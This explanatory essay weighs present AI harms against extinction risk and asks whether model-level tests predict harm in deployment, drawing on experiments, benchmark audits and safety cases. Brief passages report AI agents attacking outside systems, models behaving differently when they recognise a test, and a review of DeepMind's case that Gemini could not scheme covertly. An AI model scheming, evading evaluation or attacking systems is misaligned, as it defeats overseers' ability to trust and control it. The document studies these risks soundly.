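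thezvi replies that Hugging Face could have applied beforehand to the programmes that give trusted defenders fuller access. OpenAI added it to such a programme after the attack. This is a good answer for a company with its own security team, but a small hospital is unlikely to apply for access before it needs it. Companies that restrict their models would have to approve defenders in advance, and quickly in an emergency.

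Laws that apply before development face a harder problem, because legislators would have to identify dangerous systems that don't exist yet. The Centre for Future Generations points to a proposal to regulate agents that plan over long periods. These agents are also among the most useful, and OpenAI considers persistence crucial for complex work, so a broad ban would stop much harmless research. Olson suggests a narrower rule, that a company probably shouldn't build systems with advanced hacking abilities if it can't contain them. Regulators could enforce a rule like this by inspecting a laboratory's isolation and monitoring before a large training run, without predicting exactly what the model will be able to do.

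Finally, a developer who waits until a model seems perfectly safe will never learn about the faults that only show up in use. Gradual release avoids much of this problem. The developer can give the model to a few customers, see what goes wrong, and withdraw it if necessary, as long as it hasn't published the weights.

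## The view that present harms should come first

Some researchers think the field should first address the harm AI systems already do, and that talk of human extinction distracts from this. The strength of their case depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether research can prevent one. There is little evidence that talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms, but its effect on lawmakers and funders is still unclear.

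### The case for starting now

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) answered the statement on extinction risk the day it came out, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They accepted that a future AI system might wipe out humanity, and that recent progress had perhaps made this more likely. But they held that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They believed that most of the signatories expected runaway AI to be a long way off and to require an unpredictable scientific advance.

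Lazar and colleagues wrote that AI systems were already hurting particular groups of people, and would increase inequality and help governments and companies restrict freedom. They argued that people could start reducing these harms immediately, and asked why anyone should trust a society to control future AI if it won't do the hard work of dealing with the AI it has. They thought extreme risks should be part of the discussion but should not dominate it.

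They were also suspicious of the people raising the alarm. A reckless or malicious person with AI could do the same damage as a rogue system, and much sooner. The executives who signed the statement were in the best position to use AI to gain wealth and power, and the rules they proposed could strengthen that position. Lazar and colleagues added that executives who really thought their next systems might kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

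Many researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies bias, exploitation and unaccountable power in AI, share this view. Texas Public Radio lists facial recognition, the treatment of workers, autonomous weapons and the environmental cost of data centres among their concerns. One of the best-known researchers, Timnit Gebru, co-led Google's ethical AI team until she left in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the problems of language models. According to *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), Gebru wants AI companies held liable under existing laws and describes their position as "a ploy for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that serve the companies themselves.

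It is harder now than in 2023 to argue that runaway AI is far off. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who supported Coxon in September 2026, said that the risk from present models was low but that AI was starting to improve itself faster than Anthropic had expected (TheWrap, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, 2026). If he is right, extinction risk may be urgent too. But the challenge to the executives has become stronger, because some of them say they believe in the danger and continue to build AI.

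### A comparison of expected losses

Opponents of this view argue that even an unlikely catastrophe deserves a lot of effort if the loss would be large enough. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) explains that a tiny reduction in such a risk can have enormous expected value. Extinction is also irreversible, whereas a court can compensate an applicant whom a hiring program wrongly rejected, and the employer can fix the program.

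Let $p$ be the probability of extinction, $r$ the share of that probability that some extra work removes, and $N$ the number of people who would die. Then

$$\text{expected lives saved}=p\times r\times N$$

The numbers in this example are illustrative, except for the world population of about 8 billion. Suppose a donor could spend $100 million on present harms and spare a million people a serious injustice, such as a wrongful arrest or the loss of a job. If the donor thinks 100 such injustices are as bad as one death, this does as much good as preventing 10,000 deaths. The table shows what the same money might do to prevent extinction.

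| Probability of extinction ($p$) | Share of the risk removed ($r$) | Expected lives saved | Better use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 800,000 | Preventing extinction |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 800 | Present harms |
| 0.01% | 1 in 1,000 | 800 | Present harms |
| 0.01% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.8 | Present harms |

The two uses are equally good when $p\times r$ is 1.25 in a million. If $p$ is 10 per cent, the money has to remove only one part in 80,000 of the risk. If $p$ is 0.01 per cent, it has to remove one part in 80, which is a lot to expect from $100 million.

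Public arguments are mostly about $p$, which Hubinger puts at more than 10 per cent for the next decade. Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that Elon Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity as high as 20 per cent, and that Amodei sees a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean something short of extinction. No record of similar events exists to check any of these numbers against.

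But $r$ matters just as much and is even harder to estimate, because one has to know what would cause the catastrophe as well as how likely it is. Hubinger also said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A donor could take this to mean that the problem is neglected and more research would help a great deal, or that nobody knows how to make progress and the money would achieve very little. The value of $r$ could even be negative. Training from human preferences began partly as safety research and helped make chatbots popular, which may have sped up the race between companies.

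Counting future generations also changes the result. If the donor includes a thousand potential future people for everyone alive today, every figure in the third column grows a thousandfold, and preventing extinction is the better choice in all but the last row. Critics object that with a large enough $N$, a guess about a minuscule probability will outweigh any number of actual victims. That is a good reason to distrust the calculation when $p$ is tiny, but a weaker objection to someone who believes $p$ is 10 per cent, because the first row counts only people already alive.

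### What is owed to people already harmed

Someone can also reject the calculation. A company whose software discriminates against women has wronged them, and it can't make up for this by giving money to prevent extinction. On this view, the victims have a claim on the company that doesn't depend on what else the money could achieve. This is a convincing argument about what companies, regulators and courts should do. It has less bearing on what a researcher or donor who had no part in the harm should prioritize.

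*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* warns against treating existential risk as the most important danger, because wealthy countries may try to reduce future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering" in poorer ones. It gives the example of misinformation in Kenya, which was a serious problem even before modern language models. But if extinction could come within ten years, its victims would include the people who are suffering now. Their poverty is a reason to ask them what they fear most, but it doesn't settle which danger is greater.

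The argument for putting present harms first is separate from the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from those harms. A person could accept either one without the other. The claim about distraction is empirical, and researchers have begun to test it.

### Experiments on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines with short opening texts that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that stylistic differences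 wouldn't affect the results.

The participants then rated various harms. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years and how large its impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who had read about catastrophe should have rated immediate harms lower. These are the effects of the catastrophe headlines:

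| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
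| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they ran many tests. Six of the seven changes in ratings of immediate harm are increases, though only one is clearly more than chance. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual cut-off of 0.05. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one from each category.

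The experiments found no consistent sign of distraction. In the third, participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction pushes out fear of bias. But the paper's title slightly overstates the result, because failing to find a consistent effect doesn't rule out a small one.

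The experiments also leave out one of the main ways distraction could happen. An editor may run a story about extinction instead of one about a faulty benefits system, and readers may then never hear about the faulty system. Hoes and Gilardi chose what people read, so they couldn't measure this. Five headlines in a survey may also have less effect than months of news coverage.

Public worry is also different from research money or lawmakers' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, accepts that the experiments are evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms. It leaves open whether such talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' priorities. A legislative committee with time for only one AI bill has to choose between the two concerns, even if voters worry about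 both.

### Distraction in politics and funding

The most careful analysis of the wider claim is *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). It divides this claim into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: more hype and investment, more influence for executives, public debate that AI companies steer towards the future, and laws about future AI. It finds little evidence for any of them. One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can judge most of the arguments for themselves.

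Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this rise than fear of extinction. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also had great influence over policy, and they usually played down their products' dangers. AI companies respond to present harms that threaten their reputations. For example, Google took its Gemini image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on matters such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

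These are good replies to the claim that talk of extinction explains most of what has gone wrong, but they are less convincing about law, where more has happened since. California now has SB 53, which is largely about catastrophic risk, alongside its laws on present harms. In Congress, the two kinds of law may conflict directly. Leicht's *The Flood* describes the Great American AI Act, a draft that two House members presented in June 2026. The draft would make the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI federal law and, in exchange, override many other state laws on AI. If those included protections against deepfakes or unfair hiring software, people would lose them in return for rules about catastrophe. But it is only a draft, and the AI industry had long wanted to override state laws, so fear of extinction is at most part of the cause.

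Some of the media evidence can be read in two ways. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (AI as Normal Technology, autumn 2026) that the summer's attacks by AI agents got far less attention than Coxon's warning of extinction. They blame a media environment that favours existential risk over better-grounded concerns. But the attacks had received little coverage for weeks before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have crowded them out. It may even have led some people to read about the attacks for the first time.

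Whether donations to AI safety take money from work on present harms depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. Someone who gives to AI safety to prevent extinction might have given to pandemic prevention instead, in which case research on hiring bias has lost nothing. *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026) attributes the conflict between the two fields mostly to misunderstandings, and places at its centre the idea that they compete for a fixed pool of attention and resources. The pool of money is growing. Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become rich when their companies go public, and to spend some of the money on AI policy. But lawmakers' time and the supply of experienced researchers can't grow nearly as fast.

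Emphasising present harms could also distract from a risk that has not yet materialised. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite writers who thought the COVID-19 pandemic had a similar effect, drawing attention away from slower dangers such as climate change and the spread of nuclear weapons.

### How present harms could lead to catastrophe

If present harms make a catastrophe more likely, reducing them also helps prevent one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a *Nature* editorial that called for people to stop talking about AI doomsday, argues from general principles of risk management that we should care about both present and catastrophic risks and the connections between them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace particular connections.

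They use the idea of an existential risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. Social media is an example. Companies use AI to choose posts that keep people on their sites, and posts that cause anger do this well. Misinformation spreads and people trust public authorities less. When a dangerous virus appears, fewer people accept vaccines or follow quarantine rules, so the outbreak becomes harder to stop.

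Other connections involve political power. Governments that compete over AI may neglect safety, and rivalry between nuclear powers could make a first strike more likely. AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen count such a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survives, because it would destroy people's long-term prospects.

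These connections are plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present them as a hypothesis and don't estimate how much risk each one adds. Long chains of events can also be unlikely. If a chain has four independent steps, each with a one in two chance of happening, all four happen only one time in 16. Somebody who cares only about extinction might still do more to prevent it by working on it directly.

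The argument also covers only some present harms. It gives a reason to work on surveillance and misinformation, but hardly any reason to help someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software. An ethics researcher might well object that the refusal matters whether or not it adds to existential risk.

### Methods that serve both ends

Researchers can also avoid the choice by working on methods that reduce both present and future harms. One good candidate is a monitor that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. Rishub Jain, a former Google DeepMind researcher, is building one at a new charity, Sampura Research, according to NDTV Profit. His "judge" would combine an AI reviewer with people, and might ask a person to decide when the AI is unsure. In 2024, he and his colleagues at DeepMind found that people and AI together were better at finding weaknesses in models than AI alone,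 though the difference was fairly small.

A monitor like this could stop a customer-service agent from sending a stranger someone's bank details, or a laboratory agent from breaking into another company. The same research helps in both cases. The monitor would do less against superhuman AI, whose actions the person and the AI reviewer might both fail to understand. It would also miss a lot of discrimination, because a single rejected job application looks ordinary and someone has to compare thousands of decisions to find the bias.

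Removing bias and abuse from training data mainly helps with present harms, since it can make a model less likely to insult people or repeat stereotypes. Swoboda and colleagues concede that it would be ineffective on some accounts of existential risk, and that there may therefore be some trade-off between work on present harms and work on existential risk. For example, removing offensive websites from the training data would probably not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Developers can also address a catastrophic risk by removing material on dangerous viruses, but they have to look for different documents and test for different results.

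### Relations between the two camps in 2026

The camps moved closer together in 2026, mostly because both objected to the speed of AI development. NDTV Profit reported in August that they were starting to unite over this. They also share some concerns. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind that summer because Google had licensed technology to the Pentagon without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, two of the ethics camp's main concerns. DeepMind employees in London were trying to form a union, partly to influence how the company uses its technology.

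Politicians formed similar alliances. In September, the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon both argued for tight restrictions on AI at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. According to Texas Public Radio, Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, whereas Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and an end to China's access to American AI.

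Narayanan and Kapoor now agree with much of the safety camp's case about preparation. They credit effective altruists with championing pandemic preparedness, which a 2019 report said would cost most countries only one or two dollars per person a year, and they think governments have neglected catastrophic cyber attacks even more. But they reject existential risk from AI and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. They think people who warn of extinction are sincere but wrong, and that the warnings harm AI safety. This charge is much milder than Gebru's accusation of a ploy, so the critics of extinction talk are divided too.

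Safety and ethics researchers still work largely apart, on what Roytburg and Miller describe as parallel tracks with different methods and institutions. The two groups also disagree about what to test. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, told NDTV Profit that the industry relies too much on general benchmarks. She compared AI with medicine, where regulators approve a drug for a particular illness, dose and type of patient. Safety researchers who fear a model's general abilities can accept tests for specific uses and still think such tests miss the main danger.

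The Effective Altruism Forum post *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI* claims that these differences hardly affect the policies each camp recommends. That may be true of rules on transparency or independent testing, but it isn't true of a pause on training new models, which would give safety researchers more time but wouldn't stop a hiring program that already discriminates.

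## Whether tests of a model predict what happens in use

Tests of a model by itself are good at showing that it has a dangerous ability, but much worse at predicting how often it will hurt people in a particular use. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think safety depends mostly on how a model is deployed, disagree with the companies that set capability thresholds about how well tests predict what happens in use. If a model's test scores reliably predicted the harm it later caused, developers could worry less about who uses it and for what. Most available studies rate text and don't count actual harm, so they are better evidence that context matters than of how much.

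### What common benchmarks measure

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write a deployed system's behaviour $B$ as

$$B=f(M,S,C)$$

Here $M$ is the model's weights, $S$ is what developers build around them (such as instructions, memory and tools), and $C$ is the deployment context. Suppose two clinics use the same model for advice on drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other has the model first ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. A test of the weights alone gives both clinics the same score, although the second is more likely to catch an allergy.

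The argument is hard to dispute, but its importance depends on how much existing tests leave out. To find out, Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 benchmarks against eight properties that matter when people work with a system, such as whether the system asks about unclear requests, lets the user steer its work and helps the user check its answers. Two trained coders from outside the team read each benchmark's documentation and scored each property 0 if the benchmark didn't measure it, 1 if it measured it partly and 2 if it measured it explicitly.

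The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores, or 94 per cent. That figure is flattering, because most scores were zero and two people who usually guessed zero would often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of scores on which the coders agreed and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each used each score. Here $p_e$ was a little over a half, and kappa came to 0.87, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The coders therefore applied the rules consistently. Kappa can't tell us whether the eight properties were the right ones, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a list drawn from other safety research would have produced a different audit.

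None of the 16 benchmarks measured whether an answer helps the user check it, and only one got even partial credit for user control. WildBench draws on more than a million logs of real chats but scores only a single reply in each task, so using real conversations doesn't solve the problem by itself.

The audit is weaker evidence against capability thresholds, because none of these benchmarks was designed to measure a model's ability to hack or to help with biological weapons. Companies may also rely little on public benchmarks. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), benchmark developers who work in industry said their companies don't use published benchmarks in the safety tests that inform important decisions.

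### The same instructions in three models

Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested what happens when the weights stay fixed and the surroundings change. They gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions, 12 of which left out something important. Each model answered every question under four sets of standing instructions, which made 180 transcripts in all. The coders scored these without knowing which instructions the model had received. The table shows how well the answers to the 12 incomplete questions helped users check them, on a scale from 0 to 2:

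| Model | Plain chatbot | Ask for missing facts first | Propose a plan first | State confidence, assumptions and ways to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With the instructions in the last column, Claude got the top score on all 12 questions, while GPT-4o's average didn't change. Llama did best as a plain chatbot, although with so few questions its differences could be due to chance. A clinic that tested only the plain chatbots would have chosen Llama, which would have been the wrong choice if the clinic then added those instructions.

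However, those instructions asked for exactly what the coders were scoring, so Claude's perfect result mainly means that it followed them. No users took part, so the test can't show whether anyone would have caught more mistakes. Developers can also test how a model responds to instructions before they release it. The result is a good reason to test models with the instructions they will have in use, but a weaker reason to think that only observation in use is enough.

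A much larger study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), compared six models in four deployment configurations on four safety benchmarks. On the sycophancy test, the models avoided simply agreeing with the user 33.8 per cent of the time when researchers accessed them directly, and almost as often, 34.5 per cent, across all four configurations. But changing the same questions from open-ended to multiple-choice changed the safety scores by about 5 to 20 percentage points, so a score can depend heavily on the form of the test.

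Surroundings can matter far more for other kinds of behaviour. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's instructions and software made its agents far less likely to attack outside systems. An evaluator therefore can't know in advance how much the surroundings will matter.

### The same answer for different people

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) compared safety ratings of the same answers when the evaluator had different information about the user. Three models answered 48 questions about health and money that the researchers had based on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in health care or finance invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3 model then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first with no information about the user and then for particular users.

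| Subject and model | No information | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

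For highly vulnerable users, the ratings were about two points lower than without any information, a drop from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". The user's vulnerability also affected the ratings more than the choice of model did. For the same model and subject, ratings for users of low and high vulnerability differed by 2.3 to 2.6 points, while for the same subject and type of user, ratings of the three models differed by little more than half a point. However, all three were leading models, and a much worse one would presumably have been rated noticeably lower.

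One of the invented users is a 17-year-old girl who has recently regained weight after anorexia and is still in therapy. She asks how someone can lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The model recommends eating a little less, moving more, and regularly tracking weight and waist size. The judge rated this advice 5 for an unknown user, and it would suit many adults, but restricting food and tracking her weight could cause this girl to relapse. The model also advises people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only at the end of its answer.

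This harm depends on who is asking, but the developer could reduce it without knowing anything about her. The model could put the warning first, or ask about health problems before it offers a plan, though this would slightly delay the answer for everyone else. So even when context matters for judging an answer, the remedy can sometimes be a change to the model.

The size of the effect is doubtful. Kempermann and colleagues told the judge that it could take a point off for highly vulnerable users, and this deduction might account for up to half of the drop. They also chose questions whose safest answer depends heavily on the user's circumstances, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary questions. They acknowledge that no experts checked the judge's ratings.

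Their other published case is less convincing. A single father with $3,500 of credit-card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance, and the model suggests keeping it in a savings account while he decides. Kempermann and colleagues call this financially damaging because the card charges over 20 per cent interest and savings earn about 4 per cent. On $3,500 the difference is about $560 a year, or $47 for a month's delay. In the same answer, the model tells him to pay off debts like this one.

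Real users may describe their circumstances, so a second experiment added up to five facts about the user to each question. With the five facts that professionals considered most relevant, the gap for highly vulnerable users shrank by 49 to 62 per cent in finance. In health it shrank by 35 to 38 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a considerable improvement from one or two extra sentences, though Kempermann and colleagues emphasise that a gap remained.

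Evidence from real patients would be better than a model's assessments of invented ones. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. This shows that a good score doesn't guarantee safe advice, but without the rate of unsafe answers, we can't tell whether the scores were useless or just imperfect.

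### Describing the context

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) argues that organisations should describe the context of use in writing before they choose any tests. It calls the result a "Context Brief" and gives the example of an invented rail company. The company wants an AI system to rank applicants for jobs as operations controllers, and a chatbot to answer its hiring staff's questions about the applicants.

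The brief names the people involved and the decisions they make, such as whether to accept or override a ranking. It notes that there are many applications, that time is short and that staff are getting used to trusting the top-ranked applicants. It also describes how harm could occur, since hurried staff may follow the ranking even if it doesn't reflect how well applicants handle disruptions. It lists what the company doesn't know, including how often staff override the ranking and whether anyone records it when they do.

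Holmes and colleagues then separate the questions that a computer test can answer from those that require observation. A computer test could show whether the system ranks the same application lower under a woman's name, but it couldn't show whether busy staff would notice. Suppose the system wrongly puts 100 good applicants near the bottom. Staff who read every application might catch 80 of these mistakes, leaving 20 applicants without a chance, while staff who trust the ranking might catch only five, leaving 95.

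Nobody has yet shown that such briefs lead to better decisions. Holmes and colleagues admit that many organisations lack the necessary skills and have incomplete records. A full brief would also be excessive for an office that only wants summaries of its meetings. But it seems a modest demand when a system helps decide who gets a safety-critical job.

Even a leading AI company's safety argument can be vague about the context in which the model runs. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend). Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the argument for three months, but couldn't tell whether it covered the model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards.

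The argument applied to "internal deployment", with no details of which teams would use the model or who would oversee them. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. A model with access to those services could do far more damage than one that helps a few researchers.

Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's tests to be moderate evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills on the test tasks, and weak evidence that it lacked them in deployment. Their standard may have been too strict for a research paper, because they deliberately looked for reasons to think the system unsafe and didn't know whether DeepMind had used the argument for a real decision or only as research. But the missing description is a problem by any standard, since nobody can check a safety claim without knowing what the system includes and where it will run.

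### When a test of the model is enough

The great advantage of DeepMind's argument is that it could cover every context at once. DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. If that is true, a model that lacks either ability could not cause severe harm by scheming, no matter who uses it or for what.

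Capability thresholds depend on similar reasoning. Let $a(M,S)$ be how well model $M$ performs a dangerous task with surrounding software $S$. Then for any particular $S$,

$$a(M,S)\le\max_{S'}a(M,S')$$

The right-hand side is the best the model can do with any software. If that isn't dangerous, no deployment can make the model dangerous in that way. But testers can try only some of the possible software, so they may underestimate the maximum. One success proves that a model has an ability, while repeated failure only makes its absence likely. Models also sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, so results may not carry over to real use, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges.

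The bound also covers only the routes to harm that the testers thought of. Barrett and colleagues point to the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. The failure shows that one change can do enormous damage after passing ordinary checks, though it was an accident and so doesn't show that a scheming model could escape detection.

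Upper bounds on a model's ability are most useful when the harm requires a rare ability. A model that can't find serious flaws in a browser won't find them no matter where it is deployed. But almost any chatbot could have given the diet advice, so a test of maximum capability would not help assess that risk. This is a large part of why people who fear cyber attacks and people who fear bad medical advice want different tests.

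Supporters of model tests also point out that there are too many contexts to test one by one. Kempermann and colleagues described each user with 14 facts. If every fact had only two values, there would be $2^{14}$, or 16,384, kinds of user. With 48 questions, that makes nearly 800,000 combinations for each model. They accept that testing every combination may be impossible and would start with vulnerable users who face serious decisions. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest testing every model with the same few sets of instructions, which would at least make the results comparable.

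Developers can also test a model on contexts sampled from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this with old ChatGPT conversations. A new model answers in place of the old one, and researchers count how often it misbehaves. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and tracked 20 kinds of undesired behaviour.

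In the study of GPT-5.4, when the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. The method also estimated the new rate more accurately than assuming no change in eight of 11 comparisons where the change was large.

This is the best evidence that a test before release can predict behaviour in use, and it works because the test includes real contexts. But old conversations can't show how people will use new tools, and replaying them doesn't show what a user did after reading the answer. The test can also miss rare harms. If a harm didn't occur once in 1.3 million representative conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 430,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, there might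 be more than 200 cases a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private data to repeat this work. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers whether they could use public collections of chats instead.

### What would settle more

Each kind of evidence supports a different claim:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
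|---|---|---|
| The model succeeds at a dangerous task | It has the ability | How often anyone will use it, or the model will use it unasked |
| The model fails despite good tools and skilled testers | It probably lacks the ability | Better tools, and routes nobody considered |
| A benchmark score | A comparison of models under the same conditions | Whether the ranking holds with other instructions and users |
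| A test of the whole system on realistic cases | How that system handles such cases | What people do with its output |
| Replayed conversations | Rates of common behaviour among similar users | Rare harms and new uses |
| Observation in use | What happened to people in that setting | Whether the same would happen elsewhere |

Field experiments could provide some of the missing evidence. The invented rail company, which hires in 20 regions, could randomly choose ten where staff see the AI ranking before they read the applications. Staff in the other ten would see it only afterwards. If the first ten regions shortlisted many more of the candidates the AI ranked highly, the company would know that the ranking was influencing its staff. It could then check whether those candidates did the job well once hired. Twenty regions are too few to detect a small effect, but they should be enough to detect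 heavy reliance on the ranking.

A record of incidents would help researchers study harms that are too rare for an experiment, provided it also counted uses that went well. Anthropic's review of its tests gives a rate of breaches because it counted all the runs as well as the three breaches, whereas METR's list of incidents has no total from which to calculate a rate. A record of incidents would also need to include the model's version, tools, permissions and safeguards.

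With enough such data, researchers could compare different models in the same kind of use, and the same model in different uses. Developers would be right to concentrate on testing the model if harm varied mostly between models, but they should put more effort into permissions, monitoring and training for users if it varied mostly between uses. The result could easily be different for bad advice than for cyber attacks. There would be no incidents to count for catastrophes that have never happened, so capability tests would still have to provide much of the evidence about them.

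## How researchers divide their effort between present and future risks

The leading AI companies publish much more research on training and testing models before release than on what happens once people use them. This split only loosely matches the one between present harms and possible catastrophes, since developers can work on either before a release. In surveys, most AI researchers say they want more safety research, though more of them worry about misinformation than about machines taking over.

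### What companies and universities publish

The most detailed count comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). These institutions published 9,439 papers on generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025. Strauss and colleagues classed 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as research on safety and reliability.

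The researchers first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing", which removed about half the papers. A language model rejected most of the rest and put each remaining paper into one of eight categories: testing, alignment, interpretability, ethics and bias, privacy and security, policy, agents, and risks after deployment. A paper could have only one category, so a method for training bias out of a model had to count as either alignment or ethics. Each institution got credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

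The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing and published little on ethics and bias, which had become mainly a university subject. Only about 15 to 35 per cent of the testing papers dealt substantively with models in use. The range is wide because two chatbots made the estimate from titles and abstracts and couldn't classify many of the papers.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with eight risky topics:

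| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Share classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Influence on users, such as flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Commerce, including advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
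| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

Their best-known result is that these topics made up only 4 per cent of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6 per cent of the universities', but most of that research has nothing to do with safety. The last column of the table implies that about 114 of the papers on these topics were safety research. After the adjustment for shared authorship there were 693 safety papers in total, so roughly one in six dealt with a topic on the list, which is still a modest share.

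The search also missed some relevant work. It counted a paper as medical only if its title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so it could have left out a study of patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms.

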